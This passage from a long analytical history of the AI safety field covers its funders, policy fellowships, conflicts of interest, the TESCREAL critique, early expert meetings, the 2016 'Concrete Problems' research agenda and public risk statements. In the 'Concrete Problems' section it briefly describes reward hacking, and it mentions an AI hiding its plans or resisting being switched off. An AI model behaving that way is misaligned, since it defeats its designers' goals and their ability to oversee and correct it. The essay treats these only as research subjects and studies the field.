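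The 72 per cent figure is roughly right for a researcher who wants to work outside the companies, who would struggle to find other funding after a rejection from Coefficient. The lower figures are better for judging who decides what safety research gets done anywhere.

Manifund's expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with 54 per cent coming from Coefficient. Coefficient's share is falling even though its giving has more than doubled. But counting by organisation somewhat understates the influence of individual donors. For example, Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF is counted under SFF, and BlueDot Impact, which has taken over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025.

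### The new money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is moving quickly mainly because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because other donors may soon have a great deal of money to give and the field should have organisations ready to use it.

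Those other donors are mostly people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. One per cent of that would roughly match everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Bradley Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early employees could have their donations matched three to one. About half the staff use a matching scheme.

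It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly continue inside the company, and it has named only one possible use for the new fund, which is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive the money.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients, and safety researchers had no way to apply.

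Governments have put in less, often alongside donors and companies. When the US National Science Foundation set up a $20 million AI safety programme in 2023, Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of it. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which gives researchers up to £1 million each and has funded over 60 projects. The fund started with £15 million in 2025, and OpenAI later added about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences also back it. Its advisers include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. A grant from this fund carries a government's authority, unlike one from an effective altruist foundation, even where some of the money comes from the same people.

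A few older foundations have also begun funding the field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. These grants are tiny compared with Coefficient's, but they come from a fortune the Packard family made in computers decades before Anthropic was founded.

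### Fellows in Washington

Donors also paid for people to work on policy. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort of its Technology Policy Fellowship, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered training in AI and biotechnology policy, then a fully funded post of six or twelve months in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. A separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran a similar scheme with $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures gave it a further $11.8 million in 2023.

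In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported critics' fear that the fellows would draw attention away from more immediate problems. "Covert" seems too strong for the funding itself, because Open Philanthropy had advertised its fellowship publicly, but people dealing with a congressional office may not have known who paid the fellows working there.

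Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows may work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes his criticism and Horizon's reply that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work entirely to the host office. Its fellows had worked for nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

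There is good evidence that the fellowships gave people access, but much less that they changed policy. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many effective altruists favour restrictions on chip exports, but so do national security hawks with no connection to the movement, and a senator can choose a fellow who already agrees with him. Any effect may outlast the grant, since several fellows later got permanent government jobs.

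### Ties between funders and grantees

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has ties to nearly everyone it deals with. According to Transformer, its founder and several researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it hired former staff of Coefficient and Longview. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, though the ties still look bad from outside.

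People also move between funders and companies. Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He had led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. Colleagues had summarised those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

Moskovitz had the most obvious financial conflict, because he invested early in Anthropic while his foundation paid for research and policy work that affected the company. Pollard reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it will by default donate the shares from its own investments in AI or biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

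These steps deal with personal profit, but the field may still come to depend on Anthropic's share price. If the company's staff become major donors, a non-profit that calls for strict regulation of Anthropic may be criticising its own future funders. The Astralis Foundation, which supports safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees for this sort of reason. It would rather have "well over a dozen" donors, none of them dominant.

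Several funders also ask people in the field to judge one another's applications. In 2026 SFF invited nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 contested proposals, though it said the panel could not approve or veto grants. One of the nine, the research institute FAR.AI, had received money from SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, expects to direct about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky and other well-known writers on the forum, so for this money, at least, a reputation on LessWrong is now fairly directly connected to who gets funded.

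Specialists are often the only people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which is why scientific agencies use peer reviewers. But an applicant who doubts the premises these specialists share has few other places to apply for funding.

Funders can also influence what people say in public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for a grant to an alignment researcher after learning of public statements it considered contrary to its values. The company that runs SFF's process has also said it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That may be a sensible policy, but it means that someone who wants to warn the public in strong terms has to consider how donors will react as well as how the public will.

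### The TESCREAL argument

Critics of the field have also asked why these donors had this cause in the first place. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR institute, and Émile Torres gave an ambitious answer in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. They argue that a bundle of ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves;
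- extropianism, an optimistic early version of it;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence;
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading mind through the universe;
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which also hoped to perfect humanity. They argue that people who promise utopia from AGI and people who fear extinction from it belong to the same tradition, and that both help make AGI seem inevitable. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

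Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label helps explain the race to build AI or the people in it. The label has some historical basis, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for the Extropians mailing list and effective altruists supplied most of the early money. But it is a poor predictor of what people will do. Tallinn's priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, off-switches and committees with the power to veto projects, while other people from the same circles founded the companies he wants to slow down. A shared ideology can't by itself explain why some of them build AGI and others try to stop it.

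A cruder version of the argument now comes from the political right. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed in a 2026 report that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion. Supporters of faster AI development took this as proof that donors had manufactured "doomerism". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's article on the report deceptive. Manifund's database of AI safety grants lists only about $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders since 2007. An AI model assigned most of the database's categories, and some may be wrong, but the $5.9 billion very probably includes a lot of spending on things other than AI safety.

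### What money can and cannot explain

Donor money largely explains the number of full-time posts. Without these donors, MATS alumni would have had far fewer places to work, and some of the institutes in this section might not exist.

Donor money also has some influence on which topics researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders "and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested a similar mechanism in universities, where students need advisers and funders need people to fund. But interpretability also appeals to researchers who simply want to know how neural networks work, so we can't attribute all of its popularity to donors.

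The most visible effect is on speed. BlueDot's application for small grants takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. Someone can be paid to research an idea by the week after it appears on a forum, whereas a government programme may take most of a year.

Funding is a much weaker explanation for why people who didn't need the money came to believe the claim. Geoffrey Hinton had a Turing Award and a long career at Google behind him when he began to warn of catastrophe in 2023. Frazier pointed out that the people concerned come from many countries and professions, and include AI developers who would lose from strict regulation. Donors may have influenced such people indirectly by paying for arguments and experiments they later read, but funding a paper does not make a senior scientist agree with it.

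The timing also counts against the view that money came first. Since the start of 2024, Coefficient has committed several times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the time Hinton and others spoke out. Much of the largest spending therefore followed the change in expert opinion, and Coefficient says it increased its funding because AI has progressed faster than it expected.

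## How the subject entered machine-learning research

Most machine-learning researchers already had jobs and grants, so donors could not get them to work on catastrophic AI risk just by offering salaries. Some of the most senior researchers first discussed it at three invitation-only meetings between 2009 and 2017, where they could speak without being quoted.

### Three private meetings

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel's task was to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them established AI researchers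 and none from MIRI or FHI. Two of the members, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, later became prominent sceptics.

Nineteen members of an AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The meeting was private, and members first spoke about it to other scientists in July, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The interim report that followed, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. A 2012 book reprinted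 the report, still labelled as interim.

The report's tone hid some differences of opinion. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, reports that one member, David McAllester, said computers could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Few readers of the report would have guessed that a member held this view, though it was a forecast about ability, and McAllester may still have thought people would keep control.

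The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the second meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including DeepMind's three founders, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, along with economists and lawyers. Horvitz and Selman were on the organising committee. Journalists were not allowed, and nobody could share a participant's talk or remarks without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* reports that the organisers did not announce the meeting until it was over. They then published many of the slides, an open letter and a list of research priorities.

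Selman's slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, are the best record of how the mood had changed. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. His main explanation was that machine perception was finally starting to work after more than 50 years, thanks partly to neural networks that many researchers had given up on. This supports the view that better AI made the warnings credible. But Selman wrote that there was still no consensus on what to do about the risk.

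FLI held the third meeting in January 2017, back at Asilomar, with more than 150 people. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two leaders of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) who do not appear in the 2015 photograph, gave talks, as did Hassabis. Ng and Etzioni sat on panels. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, known for their work on AI's present harms, also attended. Confidentiality was looser, under a rule that Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, calls a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement. Organisers posted talks only if the speakers approved, and expected to post almost everything.

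The main product was a list of 23 principles. FLI drafted them from existing reports, revised them after surveying the participants, had small groups debate the wording, and kept only versions that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One principle is to plan against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, which even someone who thinks that impact is close to zero can accept (Conn, 2017, *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*). Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted it but told FLI that he disliked its apparent suggestion of imminent danger, which he called a distraction from job losses and terrorism (Future of Life Institute, 2017, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*).

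The 90 per cent figure does not represent AI researchers as a whole, because FLI chose whom to invite and people who thought the subject absurd had little reason to come. Blue and Hogan also criticise the use of Asilomar as a model, noting that policymakers often cite it as a successful way to promote expert consensus and contain public controversy. Even so, the 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public, and only eight years later the 2017 meeting produced a list of principles that mentions existential risk. Eight of the panel's 25 members attended the 2017 meeting. The tone therefore changed partly because new people took part and partly because others, such as Selman, had changed their minds.

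### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A principle gives a graduate student nothing to test. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered five problems that a student could work on. The six authors were at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them had been in Puerto Rico. They treated the risk as one of "accidents" caused by poor design:

- **Side effects:** the system damages things that its objective does not mention.
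- **Reward hacking:** it finds a loophole in the way its designers score it.
- **Scalable supervision:** people cannot afford to check often enough whether it is doing what they really want.
- **Safe exploration:** it has to learn by trial and error without doing something disastrous.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets conditions unlike those in its training.

The running example is a household cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) illustrates safe exploration with a robot that must not put the mop into an electrical socket while trying faster ways to mop.

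The problem of side effects restates one of the oldest worries in the field. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips because its goal gives no value to anything else. Roytburg and Miller (2025) connect the 2016 side-effects problem to this story in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

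Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. The direct route takes three seconds and scores 7, but the robot breaks a vase on the way. Going round the vase takes five seconds and scores 5. The robot takes the direct route because breaking the vase doesn't affect its score. If its designer adds a penalty of 5 points for breaking the vase, the direct route scores only 2 and the robot goes round.

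A penalty for breaking a vase does not protect the laptop or the sleeping cat in the next room. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that a complicated environment has too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to list. A designer could instead penalise any change that the robot cannot undo, and researchers later built a simple simulated world to test whether an agent avoids irreversible states. Another method, inverse reward design, has the agent treat its stated objective as incomplete, which prevents some but not all side effects.

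A student can run such an experiment, measure the result and publish it. But the translation left out the kind of behaviour that active loss of control depends on, such as an AI hiding its plans or resisting being switched off. A robot that breaks a vase is doing neither. A researcher could therefore accept all five problems and still think that AI would never escape human control.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to set their field apart by contrasting it favourably with activities they call non-science. In this way, scientists gain authority and jobs, deny them to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. They stress different features of science depending on the rival. Gieryn's main example is the Victorian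 physicist John Tyndall, who had to distinguish science from the Church, which had more authority, and from engineering, which had more practical success.

The 2009 panel did boundary work in this sense when it contrasted the judgement of AI scientists with the views of "futurists and science-fiction authors". Horvitz, a little like Tyndall, told The New York Times that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture. Amodei's group moved the boundary by describing part of the same worry in terms of objective functions and training data, which machine-learning researchers already regarded as their subject. By January 2017 the Future of Life Institute was introducing Amodei to the other guests as a co-author of the paper (*Participants & Attendees*, 2017).

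*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems from the 2016 scheme with real cases to look for what the scheme misses. The scheme counts harm as an accident only if the designer had some task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It therefore excludes harm from a system that works exactly as its owner wishes, such as a surveillance tool.

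### How colleagues received it

Stuart Russell was the most senior AI researcher to take up the cause early. He raised the risk on a conference panel in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book, and published an article about it with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark in April 2014. He helped organise both FLI conferences. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he also wrote the first draft of the 2015 letter and research priorities with Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey.

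Krueger, then a deep learning student, hoped that Russell's support would settle whether serious people worried about AI. He recalls that his colleagues in deep learning instead dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that machine learning had overtaken. They listened to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who by Krueger's account all played down the risk at first. Frickel and Gross expect high-status supporters to help a movement, but status in one part of a discipline evidently does not always carry over to another.

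*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Russell's description of how technical audiences react to the subject. Some listeners deny that the problem is real, others accept it but argue against working on it, and others propose an instant solution. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the risk is serious, also collected skeptics' insults, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". He argues that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" because knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in its safety. This has some merit, since software developers are often poor judges of security, but his standard would exclude most people who examined the arguments for AI risk and rejected them.

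Krueger thinks the mood changed around 2016, partly because of *Concrete Problems* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. Bengio had moved from dismissing the concern to thinking a few people should work on it. Ng still compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own research. He felt they were humouring him like a cult member so that they could change the subject.

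This is one man's memory, and he wanted to convince the people he describes, but it fits the 2016 paper's approach well. His colleagues had accepted safety as a research topic like computer vision, without accepting his reason for working on it.

### From workshops to the main conferences

The biggest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each have a competitive main track, where acceptance matters a lot for careers, and smaller workshops, where organisers can try out new subjects. Andrus, Dean and colleagues observed in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) that safety workshops were a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI's conference by early 2021. Safety research had no conference of its own at that time. Fairness research had moved faster, growing from an ICML workshop into a separate conference, established in 2017 and now called FAccT.

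Roytburg and Miller's data give the best available counts for the main conferences. They combine safety and ethics:

| Conference | Years | All papers | Safety or ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2020–2024 | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICML | 2020–2024 | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |
| ICLR | 2020–2025 | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |

Together these make up 2,046 papers, or 6 per cent. Safety alone probably accounts for 3 or 4 per cent, judging by its share of the whole dataset excluding the specialist ethics conferences. The totals include some workshop papers published in the official proceedings, but nothing from the 2026 conferences.

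Most of these papers will not mention catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety covers subjects such as explaining a model's outputs and stopping users from tricking it into breaking its rules, which companies need to work on regardless of what they think about extinction. The figures show that the kind of research proposed in 2016 appears at the main conferences, but they are weak evidence of how many of the authors are worried about catastrophe.

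### The quarrel with AI ethics

Fairness researchers and safety researchers began entering the same conferences at about the same time. Andrus and colleagues trace AI safety to a fear of extinction, and fairness research to a fear that systems that classify people would worsen inequality. Krueger dates the rift between the two groups to around 2016 and cites Crawford's essay "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" as an example.

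Ethics researchers mainly complain that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. They argue that this delays justice indefinitely for the sake of a hypothetical danger. They also ask whose values an "aligned" system would serve, which safety researchers can miss if they treat alignment as getting a machine to follow its objective.

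Safety researchers reply that it may take longer to learn how to control very capable AI than to build it, so waiting for clear evidence could be fatal. They also complain that engineers can find it hard to turn the other field's demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model.

The argument about distraction assumes that the two fields draw on the same resources. This is doubtful for money, because most safety funding came from donors who had chosen that cause and might never have funded research on bias. It is more plausible for attention, because a legislative hearing has limited time and witnesses, and an hour on rogue AI leaves less for facial recognition.

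### What the co-authorship study found

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, covering machine learning, language processing and specialist meetings such as FAccT. They first kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test, the keywords let through about half of the irrelevant papers. They therefore used a language model to classify the remaining papers, from their titles and abstracts, by whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model's classifications matched human judgments more than 90 per cent of the time.

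Of the papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller drew a network linking coauthors and left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced it to 4,564 authors.

About 83 per cent of collaborations in this network were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, so roughly one in six crossed between the fields. If people chose partners without regard to field, about half would. This separation is clear, but it depends on how one treats authors who do both kinds of work. About 51 per cent of the people in the network had matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to one side. The same data could support the milder description that half of the regular authors do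 at least some work that touches both fields.

The distances between authors are less striking. Two people are one step apart if they have written a paper together and two steps apart if they only share a co-author. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were assigned at random. The figure was lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15 per cent, probably because they work in smaller, more scattered groups.

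A few people provide most of the connections between safety and ethics research. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the top 5 per cent lie on 88 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. However, when they shuffled the labels at random, the figures were still 53 and 86 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, as in most sciences, and is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

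Co-authorship also misses much of the exchange between researchers, who can read, cite and argue with work by people they would never write with. The study leaves out journals, most workshops, and preprints that never reached a conference, so it misses a lot of early safety research. It cannot show why researchers don't write together, which might be because of hostility, different training or just working in different buildings.

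### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover every effort to reduce harm from AI. They argue that a line between catastrophic and other harms separates problems with the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Most safety experiments also use present-day systems. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, researchers who run such experiments have to add that their results will carry over to much more powerful AI. Mostly, only researchers who already believe in the danger add this, so two groups could run similar experiments and only one would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of work to appear in the same venues, companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders not to require applicants to mention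 catastrophe.

One objection to the proposal is that research on catastrophic risk would lose out. The proposal's supporters answer that this research would lose only its automatic priority and could still win on its merits, though they suspect it has no more merit than other work. People who think catastrophe is likely will therefore find the proposal harder to accept. There is no agreed way to compare the harm from a biased hiring tool with the harm from an AI that escapes control, and a committee with the outlook of the 2009 panel would rank the second near the bottom. A separate field lets people with a minority view of the danger keep working until there is better evidence.

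The broader definition would still exclude some of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on who holds power over AI, and whether they hold it legitimately, often has aims other than reducing harm. Such work would fall outside their definition of AI safety, though many ethics researchers consider it the core of their subject.

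## How public statements turn reputations into authority

A minister or a newspaper editor can't easily judge a conference paper, but anyone can read a short statement and see who signed it. Organisers published such statements repeatedly between 2015 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published the most influential one, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023.

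### The sentence of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Signing this wording commits a person to very little. People can "mitigate" a risk while they keep building the technology that causes it. The sentence contains no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign alongside someone who expects it within ten years. It covers both an AI that escapes control and a terrorist who uses one, and it doesn't specify who has to act. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war concerns how much attention the risk deserves, and a signer need not think the three are equally likely. But it does put AI among dangers for which governments already have treaties and agencies.

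Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks kept the text to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster and what to do about it. He thought a long list of proposed measures would dilute the message.

CAIS explained the statement's purpose in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and CAIS wanted to make it easier by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher might know that several colleagues are privately worried and still keep quiet because she can't tell whether they would support her in public. A published list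 removes that doubt for its readers, so it can start a threshold cascade, in which each person speaks once enough others have. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private. The organisers wrote in the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

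CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Later signers therefore had some assurance that respected people would be signing with them. The published list begins with two professors, Hinton and Bengio, followed by three chief executives, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. CAIS also labelled each person either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", with Amodei and Hassabis in the first group and Altman in the second.

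The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised credentials that computer scientists respect. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists. Krueger's colleagues had been able to dismiss Russell as a representative of outdated methods, but they could hardly say that of Hinton and Bengio. The press release also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

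The Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories includes Horvitz, Selman and McAllester from the sceptical panel of 2009. Established researchers were now willing to sign a sentence about extinction, but Horvitz and Selman had not necessarily changed their views, since a person can doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely and still want governments to prepare for one. The list also includes several funders of the field, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, so it was not a sample of opinion from outside the movement.

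CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. An earlier letter calling for a pause in AI development had briefly included false signatures, such as LeCun's, which made it easier to mock. Checking took time, and some supporters complained that people they had persuaded to sign were still missing from the list days later.

Officials soon took up the sentence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said within days that his government was looking at it very carefully, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, urged the world that month to take the scientists' warnings seriously. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. The statement doesn't fully explain this interest, since politicians were already paying attention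 and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier in May. But it gave officials a short sentence to quote, signed by eminent people.

### Seven texts from 2015 to 2026

| Text | Organiser | Demand | Kind of signatory | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Mostly AI researchers, with some other scientists and business people | Over 8,000 in time | Musk gave $10 million for such research days later |
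| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Researchers and technologists, few of them from leading AI companies | Over 1,000 at first, later over 31,000 | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | CAIS | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | AI scientists, company heads, experts on other dangers | Over 350 at launch | National and international leaders cited it |
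| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists, politicians of left and right, religious figures, celebrities | Over 100,000 in time | Companies carried on |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that includes FLI | Keep humans in charge of AI | Unions, religious bodies, family and campaign groups | 42 organisations on its home page | Labour and religious groups joined the cause |
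| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 at launch, 1,171 soon after | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | CAIS | Reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | Scholars, safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates, accelerationists | Over 1,000 within a week | Anthropic sold its shares the next day as planned |

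Companies have been willing to support research, tools and priorities, but no demand that they stop doing something has succeeded. *AISN #86*, the organisers' own newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after CAIS published its November statement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Statements may still change later events, and several of these are recent.

### Precision against breadth

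More people sign a vaguer text because fewer have a reason to refuse, but each signature commits the signer to less. The two texts from spring 2023 are a good example because they came only two months apart and drew on similar fears.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Companies stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | The world treats extinction from AI as a priority |
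| Who should act | All AI companies, or governments if the companies refuse | Nobody in particular |
| How to check | See whether the training stopped | No agreed way |
| What it costs a chief executive who signs | Half a year of work on the next model | Nothing definite |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |

Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, though it did drop the pause. He probably objected to the letter's demand more than to its lack of detail. CIO Dive reported that some executives also found the pause letter vague, and there was no agreed measure of when a system became "more powerful than GPT-4".

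FLI let anyone sign its letter, whereas CAIS looked for prominent people, so the more demanding letter's total of over 31,000 names doesn't necessarily contradict the trade-off. The vaguer text brought together people with a broader range of interests, including the heads of three competing companies. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since Hinton's departure from Google and two months of news about AI came in between.

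Another problem with vague statements is that other people give them a more precise meaning. The headline of CAIS's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Guterres said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. The sentence the scientists had signed asked only that the two risks be priorities together.

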